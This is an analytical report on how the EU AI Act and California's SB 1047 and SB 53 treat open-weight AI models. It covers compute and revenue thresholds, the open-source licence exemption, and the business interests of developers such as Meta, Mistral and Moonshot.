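# Open-source exemptions in frontier AI laws and the interests of open-weight developers

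## Open-weight models, the firms behind them and the three laws

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, the French company Mistral and several Chinese laboratories publish models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on servers they control. The EU's AI Act, California's vetoed bill SB 1047 and California's later law SB 53 all contain rules for developers of the most powerful models, but they differ in what they require of developers who publish their models. Firms with money at stake in open weights took public positions on these texts, and those positions are easier to judge with an understanding of what publishing a model changes and who earns from it.

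### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. As Krywko (2026) describes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an algorithm trains a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, by adjusting billions or trillions of numerical settings as the model processes vast amounts of text. This continues until the model predicts text well. The weights contain much of what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights file and the hardware to run it can use the model.

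A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it through an app or an API (an interface for other software). The developer can log their requests, cut off abusers, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. It can do none of this with downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and it has no list of them. Anyone with a copy can run it offline, share it and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples, usually with far less computing than the original training took. The developer can delete the file from its own page, but by then other people will probably have reposted it.

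Mistral offered its flagship model, Mistral Large 4, through an API on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Between those dates, Mistral noticed that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on a German AI news site. The article says Mistral plans to tighten the safeguards over the coming months. People who run the weights themselves will get those changes only if they install a new version, and anyone who wants to use the model for an attack has good reason to keep the old one.

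Built-in refusals are also fragile, because fine-tuning can easily remove them. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, the highest rate it measured among open models, but that figure is for the weights as released. The ease of removing refusals is central to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a July 2024 account of SB 1047. Meta had trained its Llama models to refuse help with bomb-making and cyberattacks, but it probably could not stop a stranger from downloading one and undoing that training.

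"Anyone can run it" assumes some hardware. According to KIberblick, the standard version of Large 4 needs eight Nvidia B300 processors, which are data-centre equipment. But the hardware barrier is falling. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model of 816 billion parameters running on two Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the file takes up about 816 gigabytes, and the two machines together can hold about 1,000.

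Releasing only a model's weights also discloses less than open source would. With ordinary software, the source code lets an outsider see how a program works and rebuild it. The equivalent for an AI model would include code and information about how the developer trained it, though Krywko notes that researchers and standards groups still argue over how much of the training process a developer must disclose. When a developer releases only the weights, outsiders may not know what data it used or how it developed the model. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that this should make organisations cautious about adopting such models.

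An open-source licence lets people use, change and redistribute a model freely, but many open-weight licences do not. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta released a small model called Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Muse Spark Open followed in October under Meta's own licence "with limited commercial terms". The AI Act's definition of an open-source model requires both a free and open licence and public weights, architecture and usage information. Executives and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source", so a company may ask for an open-source exemption when its own licence disqualifies it.

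### Who gains, and who still publishes their best models

Meta helped make open weights popular with the Llama series, which began in 2023. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version was by far the most powerful open-weight model up to that point. In an essay that Understanding AI quotes, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs and letting suppliers standardise on them, and had gained from outsiders' improvements to the software tools it gave away. He expected similar business benefits from releasing AI models openly. He also argued that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

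Meta no longer releases the weights of its best models. On 12 October 2026 it launched the Muse Wonder series, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models", and it offers them through its API. Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a second-tier model. According to Kitson, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, treats the release as a change of direction, but it is at most a partial one because the top models remain closed. Kitson's article also links the release to the AI Act's exemption for open-source models, but this is the outlet's own interpretation. Meta did not give this reason in its announcement, and the restrictive licence makes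 it doubtful.

Openness is much of what Mistral and the American startup Reflection sell. Mistral markets "sovereign AI" to companies and public bodies that want to run and adapt a model themselves, and it stresses that it trained Large 4 from scratch on European infrastructure. It still publishes its flagship's weights, though three weeks after the API preview. Reflection released Beam, its first open model, on 16 October 2026. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) describes the target market as American companies that already use Chinese open models because they cost less. *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Reflection's chief executive: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open". The commercial argument is that a customer who holds the weights keeps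 a working model even if the supplier raises its prices or goes out of business.

The Chinese laboratories have a further reason to publish weights, because they are short of computing capacity. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and within three days had to stop taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity. It published the weights later that month. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that publication lets a company draw on computing capacity that others have built, since outside hosts can then serve the model. Chan thinks American export controls on advanced chips make this more attractive but don't fully explain it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot released the weights of its newest flagship in November, again after a period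 in which only its own apps and API offered the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls it the company's most capable open-weight model in its size class. Alibaba announced in July that it would also open its 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8. The approach has won users. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face that give Chinese models 41% of downloads over the previous year.

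Releasing an open-weight model lets rivals sell access to it without having paid for its training. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy brief from October 2026, explains that any company with servers can offer a published model, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks, and that competition among them pushes the price toward the cost of computing. Customers benefit at the expense of whoever trained the model, which is probably why the latest licences single out hosts. Mistral's licence lets a company use Large 4 internally or build it into a product, but anyone in the business of selling access to hosted models needs a separate agreement for commercial use. Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 require an agreement only above 20 million dollars in group revenue, as KIberblick explains.

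Chip and cloud companies profit from any model that people run on their equipment. Every organisation that runs a model for itself is another buyer of hardware or cloud time. Nvidia sells the processors that most of these models need, and it has invested in Reflection. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and both carry Muse Spark Open in their model catalogues. Microsoft also carries Large 4. In China, Huawei has the same incentive and has announced support for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own chips. Microsoft and Amazon also have a stake in closed models, since they have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively.

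Hugging Face depends more directly on a steady supply of open models. It hosts the weights of Large 4, Muse Spark Open and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and earns money by selling services around them. A law that made developers stop publishing would shrink its catalogue even if the law placed no duty on Hugging Face.

Startup investors have a stake in these laws through the companies they fund. According to Understanding AI, many startups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own, and SB 1047's author met a sceptical crowd in July 2024 at the headquarters of Y Combinator, a startup accelerator. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has a second interest because it has also invested in Mistral.

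OpenAI and Google publish open-weight model families but offer their most capable systems only through services they control. The leading laboratories are reluctant to release the weights of even older models. One reason, according to the Manhattan Institute's brief, is that they fear distillation, in which a competitor trains a smaller model to replicate a stronger one. The laboratories also have prices to protect, because a good free model limits what anyone can charge for a slightly better one.

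### The three laws

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law on the uses of AI. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) recounts that the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caught policymakers off guard. Negotiators then added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which others can build into many products. The Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights while supporting investment in AI. It applies to any developer who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. According to *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025), the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of a company's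 global turnover, followed in August 2026.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. Its most important co-sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, headed by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, who thought powerful AI would very likely threaten human survival. The bill would have made developers of very large models test them and take responsibility for preventing "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on infrastructure that cause at least 500 million dollars in damage. The state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the legislature approved the final version that summer after many amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so no court settled what its disputed phrases meant.

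SB 53 is Wiener's second attempt. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating the most advanced models. Their report, published in June 2025, emphasized transparency, and Wiener reworked SB 53 along those lines. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish the safety framework they follow. It also requires reports of critical safety incidents to the state and protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to vouch for a model's safety before release.

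### Three ways to favour open release

A *licence exemption* frees a developer from certain duties because of the terms on which it releases a model. Of the three laws, only the AI Act has one. It exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model falls into the Act's top tier, systemic risk. The reasoning is that people who can inspect and change a model need less documentation from its developer. Legislators who write such an exemption have to define "open", and companies have to meet that definition to qualify.

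With a *size threshold*, the law applies to open and closed developers alike, but only above some amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model), training cost or company revenue. This helps open-weight developers only as long as their models or businesses stay smaller than those of the closed laboratories. The benefit also depends heavily on where the threshold is set. The largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, was under SB 1047's threshold but over the one at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

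The remaining approach is to *limit duties to what the developer controls*. A developer that plans to release a model's weights can first test the model, guard the servers that hold it and publish a safety policy, but it cannot later switch off copies on other people's computers. SB 1047 followed this approach in its shutdown duty, which covered only copies under the developer's control. Critics read another provision as exceeding that limit. In the July 2024 text, the developer's assurance against critical harm extended to versions that others had fine-tuned, and Understanding AI concluded that the only way to comply might be not to publish the weights.

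| Law | Licence exemption | Size threshold | Duties limited to what the developer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes, below the systemic-risk tier | Yes; it also marks where the exemption normally ends | Only in part: top-tier duties include mitigating risks from the model's use |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No | Yes, by compute and cost | For shutdown, yes; for harm done with modified versions, disputed |
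| SB 53 | No | Yes, by compute, with heavier duties above a revenue limit | Largely: the duties concern the developer's own disclosures, reports and staff |

These approaches help different firms. A licence exemption most helps developers that release modest models under a standard open-source licence. It may not help Meta, Mistral or Moonshot at all, given the licence terms they chose for their largest releases in 2026. A size threshold protects startups and university groups, and the hosts and investors that depend on their work. Limiting duties to what a developer controls matters only to developers large enough to cross the threshold. In the summer of 2024, Meta was the open-weight company closest to crossing the one in SB 1047.

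## Size thresholds: which open-weight developers are covered

All three laws base their size thresholds on training compute. SB 1047 also included the cost of that compute, and SB 53 includes the company's revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that followed the veto of SB 1047, notes that thresholds often spare some firms the burden of compliance.

| Law and tier | Training compute (operations) | Money test | Other way in |
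|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose model | About 10^23, as a guide | None | A smaller model that is general enough |
| AI Act: systemic-risk model | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None | Designation by the European Commission |
| SB 1047 (vetoed): covered model | More than 10^26 | More than $100 million of computing | Fine-tuning a covered model, above a separate limit |
| SB 53: frontier developer | More than 10^26 | None | None |
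| SB 53: large frontier developer | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | None |

The lower EU figure comes from guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025. They are not legally binding, but the Commission will use them to enforce the Act. The Commission says 10^23 operations is typical for a model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model must also generate language, or turn text into images or video.

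The Act itself sets the upper figure, 10^25. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching it, or of learning that a model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

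SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, a developer might have exceeded the compute threshold for less than $100 million and stayed outside the bill.

### One model under three laws

Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.8×10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists the same figure in its database.

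Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with almost four times the compute of the AI Act's upper threshold, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, even though Meta published the weights. Because Meta released the model in July 2024, before the duties began to apply, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta could also contest the classification on the ground that, by late 2026, a model from 2024 is far behind the most advanced ones.

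The same model reaches only 38% of California's compute threshold, so SB 1047 would not have covered it, regardless of its training cost, and it is not a frontier model under SB 53. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, but the revenue test applies only to developers that have already passed the compute test. If Meta trains a model above 10^26 operations, it becomes a large frontier developer, and most of its duties concern that model.

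### Open-weight models above 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25, which dates from about mid-2025, has 33 entries. Most are closed, but the developers of at least four have published the weights. The table lists these alongside well-known open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026, using figures from a later Epoch AI table.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Estimated training compute |
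|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8×10^25 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2025 | 3.0×10^25 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | July 2024 | 2.1×10^25 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | June 2024 | 1.8×10^25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9×10^24 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8×10^24 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4×10^24 |
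| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 |

The four models above the EU threshold all date from 2024, though xAI waited a year to publish Grok-2's weights. The five newer models used about half the threshold of 10^25 operations, or slightly less. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, but all five newer models activate only a small share of their parameters for each token, and only active parameters count in the calculation. Qwen3-235B, for example, activates 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters.

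None of these models comes near 10^26. In the mid-2025 list, only xAI's Grok-3 (4.6×10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5×10^26) have figures above it, and both were closed. Epoch called the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative, and its 2026 table gives no figure for that model. Several other closed models on the list also have no figure. Any firm count of models above 10^26 in a summary of SB 53 therefore goes beyond the data. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030, counting both open and closed models.

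The estimates vary in quality. Where a developer discloses a model's size and amount of training data, Epoch can calculate the compute directly, as it did for Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4. For many closed models, it estimates compute from scores on standard tests. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9×10^24 operations, but the method gave 1.5×10^25, wrongly putting it above the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch lists 22 more models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

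Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, probably took more than 10^25 operations to train. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, but NVIDIA's page for the model lists the amount of training text as undisclosed. With 104 billion active parameters, training reaches 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the number Meta used in 2024. Epoch's figure for Qwen3-235B implies 36 trillion tokens, and the same amount would put Kimi K3 at about 2.2×10^25 operations.

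To pass 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have had to train on about 160 trillion tokens or use a great deal of computing in later stages of training. This seems unlikely, but Moonshot may have enough chips to do it. According to The Next Web, it has an arrangement with Alibaba for 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips. If these are H100s running at a typical 40% of their peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about five months.

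Moonshot would then be in the EU's top tier but still outside SB 53. Muse Spark Open and Qwen3.8 are harder to classify because their total parameter counts are a poor guide to training compute without the share of parameters active per token and the amount of training data.

### What SB 53's revenue test does

In early July 2025, SB 53 defined a "large developer" by compute alone. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed a second condition, annual revenue of $100 million, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By 5 September, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's September analysis lists the increase among several changes that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

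The September text also changed the role of the revenue test. Under the July amendments, a developer with revenue below $100 million would have had no duties under the bill, however large its model. In the final law, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, and revenue only determines how heavy the duties are. As a result, a startup with $300 million in revenue has lighter duties than it would have had under the July amendments, while one with $50 million has duties it would have avoided.

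A developer with only the lighter duties must still publish a short transparency report before or when it releases a frontier model, giving the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and the law protects its safety staff if they report dangers. Only large frontier developers have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and send the state summaries of risks from internal use.

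The revenue test can help a well-funded startup because money from investors is not revenue. A company could raise billions of dollars, spend much of it on a training run above 10^26 operations, and give away the weights while its sales are still small. Reflection might benefit if a later model passes the compute threshold. Nvidia has invested in Reflection, but a minority shareholder would ordinarily not count as an affiliate, so Nvidia's revenue would not be counted. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a startup whose sales take off in March keeps the lighter duties until January. Meta's revenue is too high for it to benefit from the test, however openly it publishes.

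Both SB 53 and the AI Act can apply to foreign developers. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, as the committee summarises it, covers any person who trains a large enough model, wherever they are located. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy or modify, so releasing weights counts. A Beijing laboratory that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would therefore fall within the definition, though California might struggle to enforce a penalty against a company with no assets in the state. Under the AI Act, offering a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market. A non-EU developer in the systemic-risk tier must also appoint a representative in the EU, even if its model is open source.

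### Thresholds compared with a licence exemption

A high size threshold protects open-weight developers better than the EU's licence exemption does. It applies regardless of licence, so Meta and Mistral can keep their commercial restrictions and still benefit. Every model in the table above is outside SB 53. Under the AI Act, the four largest models lose the open-source exemption on size alone, and developers of the smaller ones still have some duties even if their models qualify for it.

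But this is because California set a high threshold. The AI Act also has a size threshold, which is why Llama 3.1 405B faces the Act's heaviest duties. If SB 53 had used the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Meta and Nvidia would have been large frontier developers because of their 2024 open-weight models, and SB 53 has no licence exemption. An open-weight company that argues for size thresholds is in effect asking for one above the size of its own next model.

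A fixed compute threshold also covers more developers as training runs grow. The EU's open-source exemption shrinks as a result, because it stops at the systemic-risk tier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. A review was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26. That would take models the size of Llama 3.1 405B out of the top tier, unless the Commission designated them, and would let those with a suitable licence use the exemption. In September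 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

California can change SB 53's size threshold only through new legislation. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

### Capable models below the thresholds

The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. Epoch's figures give this objection considerable support. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126 after about 2.1×10^25 training operations. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 after 5.8×10^24, about a quarter of the compute. Of the two, the AI Act presumes systemic risk only for GPT-4, the weaker model.

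xAI's closed model Grok 4 scored 147, about the same as Kimi K2.5, but Epoch estimates that its training used 5×10^26 FLOP, 86 times as much compute. Epoch calls the estimate speculative, but even if it is five times too high, Grok 4 used more than ten times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. That gap is too large to dismiss, even though test scores are an imperfect guide to dangerous abilities and Kimi K2.5 came out six months later, when developers knew more about efficient training.

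Developers can also get a capable model from a smaller training run by distilling a stronger model. Training the stronger model may have taken more than 10^26 operations, but that computing normally does not count towards the smaller model's total. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek of distilling its models illicitly. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the US official Michael Kratsios offered no evidence when he made a similar claim about Kimi K3, according to The Next Web. The thresholds have this weakness whether or not the accusations are true, because distillation with permission has the same effect. Developers can also make up for less training by using more computing each time someone uses the model, which none of the thresholds counts.

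Compute is still a good measure to use because a developer can estimate it before training starts, without having to build and test the model first. Among models trained at about the same time with similar methods, those trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. However, outsiders have to trust the developer's number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check reported compute or to detect developers who use distillation to stay under a threshold.

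The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models that are equivalent to the most advanced ones. According to Epoch, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and the Commission would have to decide whether a model that far behind still counts as equivalent. SB 53 grants no such power. Its July 2025 draft would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but not add "less well-resourced developers" without new legislation. An efficient startup that trains below 10^26 operations therefore stays outside SB 53 until the legislature changes the law, however capable its model is.

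## The EU's exemption for open-source models

The AI Act's open-source exemption is spread across four provisions, and which ones apply depends on what the developer publishes. The Act distinguishes a *model*, such as a set of trained weights, from a *system*, a working product such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Article 2(12) covers systems, and Article 25(4) covers components that go into other firms' systems. A company that only puts the weights of a large language model online has released a general-purpose model, so the relevant provisions are Articles 53(2) and 54(6).

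### Systems and components

Article 2(12) looks like the broadest of the four. Under the current text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences". But it still applies to high-risk systems, systems banned under Article 5, and systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

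These exceptions cover almost everything the Act requires of systems. The Act imposes hardly any duties for a spam filter, whether or not it is open source, and an open-source chatbot must meet Article 50 like any other chatbot. The main duty the provision still removes is the duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which lawmakers softened in 2026.

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25* requires a company that provides a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies a model, tool or component for it. The agreement sets out the information, technical access and help that the supplier will give. The Act exempts suppliers who make tools and components public under a free and open-source licence, because someone who publishes a free data-cleaning library can't sign contracts with every company that uses it. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages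 these suppliers to instead publish model cards and data sheets, which are short descriptions of a model or dataset and its limits.

The exemption in Article 25 does not cover general-purpose models, whatever their licence. Read literally, the article would require Alibaba to have a written agreement with every company that builds a downloaded Qwen model into a high-risk product, including companies Alibaba does not know about. A public licence with documentation attached might count as such an agreement, but Article 25 does not settle this. The question will matter more once the high-risk rules apply; EU lawmakers have postponed them to 2027 and 2028.

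### General-purpose models

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) are the provisions that matter most to open-weight developers. They remove three duties and leave the rest in place.

| Duty of a general-purpose model's developer | Open-source model below the systemic-risk tier |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | Removed |
| Information for firms that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Removed |
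| Authorised representative in the EU, for developers based elsewhere, Article 54 | Removed |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law, Article 53(1)(c) | Stays |
| Public summary of the training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Stays |
| Cooperation with the authorities, Article 53(3) | Stays |

The developer keeps the technical documentation up to date and gives it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's architecture, its training and testing, the data, the computing resources and the energy consumption. The information for downstream firms is less detailed, but it should let them understand what the model can and cannot do and meet their own obligations.

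In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, Article 54 lets the authorities deal with the representative instead of the developer. It also requires a representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act to end the arrangement and inform the AI Office. For a laboratory in Beijing, the exemption therefore removes the only party inside the EU that would have had to report its suspected violations.

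The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because publishing weights reveals little about the training data or how the developer respected copyright, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains. The policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining.

### The Commission's conditions

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the Act's conditions on licences and public information, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning.

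The developer gets the exemption only if the licence grants the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. Access means anyone can obtain the model without paying. The developer may verify users for safety reasons, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates, for example by country of origin. The licence may require credit for the original developer and may require anyone who redistributes the model to use the same or comparable terms.

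The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a restriction to research or non-commercial use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- a requirement to get an additional licence above a certain number of users
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for specific uses

It is less clear whether a licence with safety restrictions qualifies for the exemption. One paragraph of the guidelines rules out any restriction on use beyond credit and share-alike terms. A later one allows specific limits on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. Under the later paragraph, a licence could presumably ban using the model to build weapons but not using it to train a competing model, since the second ban would protect the developer's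 business rather than the public.

To qualify, the developer also must not monetise the model, and the European Commission interprets monetisation broadly. A developer is monetising the model if it charges businesses for the model but not academics, makes users buy support to get access, or offers the model only on its own paid or advertising-funded website. Demanding personal data in exchange for the model also counts, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. A developer that makes people fill in a form before downloading the model would therefore lose the exemption if it added their details to a sales database, but not if it used the form only to screen users for security.

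The exemption allows paid extras if people can use the model freely without them. The Commission mentions support, plug-ins and premium versions with more features.

The information on usage must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for building it into a system. Article 53(1)(b) would have required the developer to give downstream firms much of this anyway, so the exemption saves less writing than the table above suggests. Most of what a qualifying developer can keep to itself is in the technical documentation: how it trained and tested the model, how the model scored, and how much computing and energy the training took.

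### The test applied to actual licences

| Terms of release | Licence and monetisation tests |
|---|---|
| MIT or Apache 2.0 | Pass |
| MIT or Apache 2.0, with the developer also selling access through an API | Pass, if people can use the published model without the paid service |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Fail: cap on user numbers |
| Mistral's licence for Large 4 | Fail: separate agreement for firms that sell hosted access |
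| Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 | Probably fail: separate agreement above a revenue limit |
| Model available only on the developer's own paid platform | Fail |

Many AI developers use the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which were written for ordinary software. Both let anyone use, change and resell the work. MIT requires little more than keeping the copyright notice, and Apache 2.0 adds a few conditions, such as marking changed files. To qualify for the exemption, a developer using either licence must still publish information on the model's architecture and use.

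Meta's Llama 3.1 licence allows most companies to use the model commercially for free. However, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Only a handful of companies are that large, but the guidelines make no exception for caps that affect few licensees. Meta's terms for the multimodal Llama 4 models withhold the licence from people and companies based in the EU, so the users the Act is concerned with lack the rights required for the exemption.

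The licence makes no difference for Llama 3.1 405B, which is already in the systemic-risk tier, but it matters for the smaller versions, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The calculation used for the 405B model gives about 7×10^23 operations for the 8-billion-parameter version and about 6×10^24 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Both are large enough to count as general-purpose models but too small for the presumption of systemic risk, so a standard licence could have exempted Meta from producing technical documentation for them.

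Selling access to a model does not by itself disqualify a developer from the exemption. DeepSeek publishes weights under the MIT licence and also sells access through an API. Customers can run the weights themselves or use another host, so DeepSeek's paid service is optional. Mistral's terms for Large 4, by contrast, stop other hosts from competing with Mistral's own service without its agreement.

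Moonshot's licence for its earlier Kimi K2 is a closer case. It adds one clause to the MIT licence, requiring products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Displaying the name is a form of credit, which the European Commission allows licences to require. But this requirement depends on the product's scale, and the Commission's only example of a scale-based clause is one that disqualifies a licence.

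Among well-known large models, the exemption mainly helps American and Chinese companies. Of the five newer models in the earlier table of training compute, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B use Apache 2.0, while Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 use MIT. All four are below the systemic-risk threshold and probably qualify if their published information is complete. Their developers also benefit from not needing an EU representative. Mistral never needed one because it is French, but it can use the rest of the exemption for the smaller models it has released under Apache 2.0.

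A developer decides for itself whether it qualifies for the exemption, without having to apply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify. A dispute over a licence would therefore probably begin in private, and outsiders might not learn how the Commission had applied its test.

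### Where the exemption ends

The exemption does not cover models in the systemic-risk tier, which normally begins at 10^25 operations. According to Recital 104, an open licence and public information are not a sufficient reason to excuse such a model from the Act's obligations. Publishing the weights can replace some of the documentation that describes a model to others, but it does not reduce the danger the model poses.

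A developer that trains progressively larger models loses the exemption all at once. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 9×10^24 operations and its successor with 1.2×10^25, and releases both under Apache 2.0. For the first, it must have a copyright policy and a training summary and cooperate with the authorities. For the second, it has every duty in the table above, plus the top tier's duties to assess and reduce risks. Because the Act classifies models rather than companies, the laboratory keeps the exemption for the first model.

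The laboratory can try to regain the exemption by arguing that the second model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the model leaves the systemic-risk tier, and Article 53(2) should apply to it again. Kimi K3 would probably still not qualify even then, because of Moonshot's licence terms.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package intended to simplify compliance, but left the open-source exemption for general-purpose models unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments between Article 50 and Article 56, and the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53* shows no changes.

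Article 2(12) also kept its wording, but it now protects fewer systems because it does not cover anything banned by Article 5, and the amendments added two bans there. One covers AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A developer breaks these bans by releasing a system intended to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result, achievable without significant technical modification.

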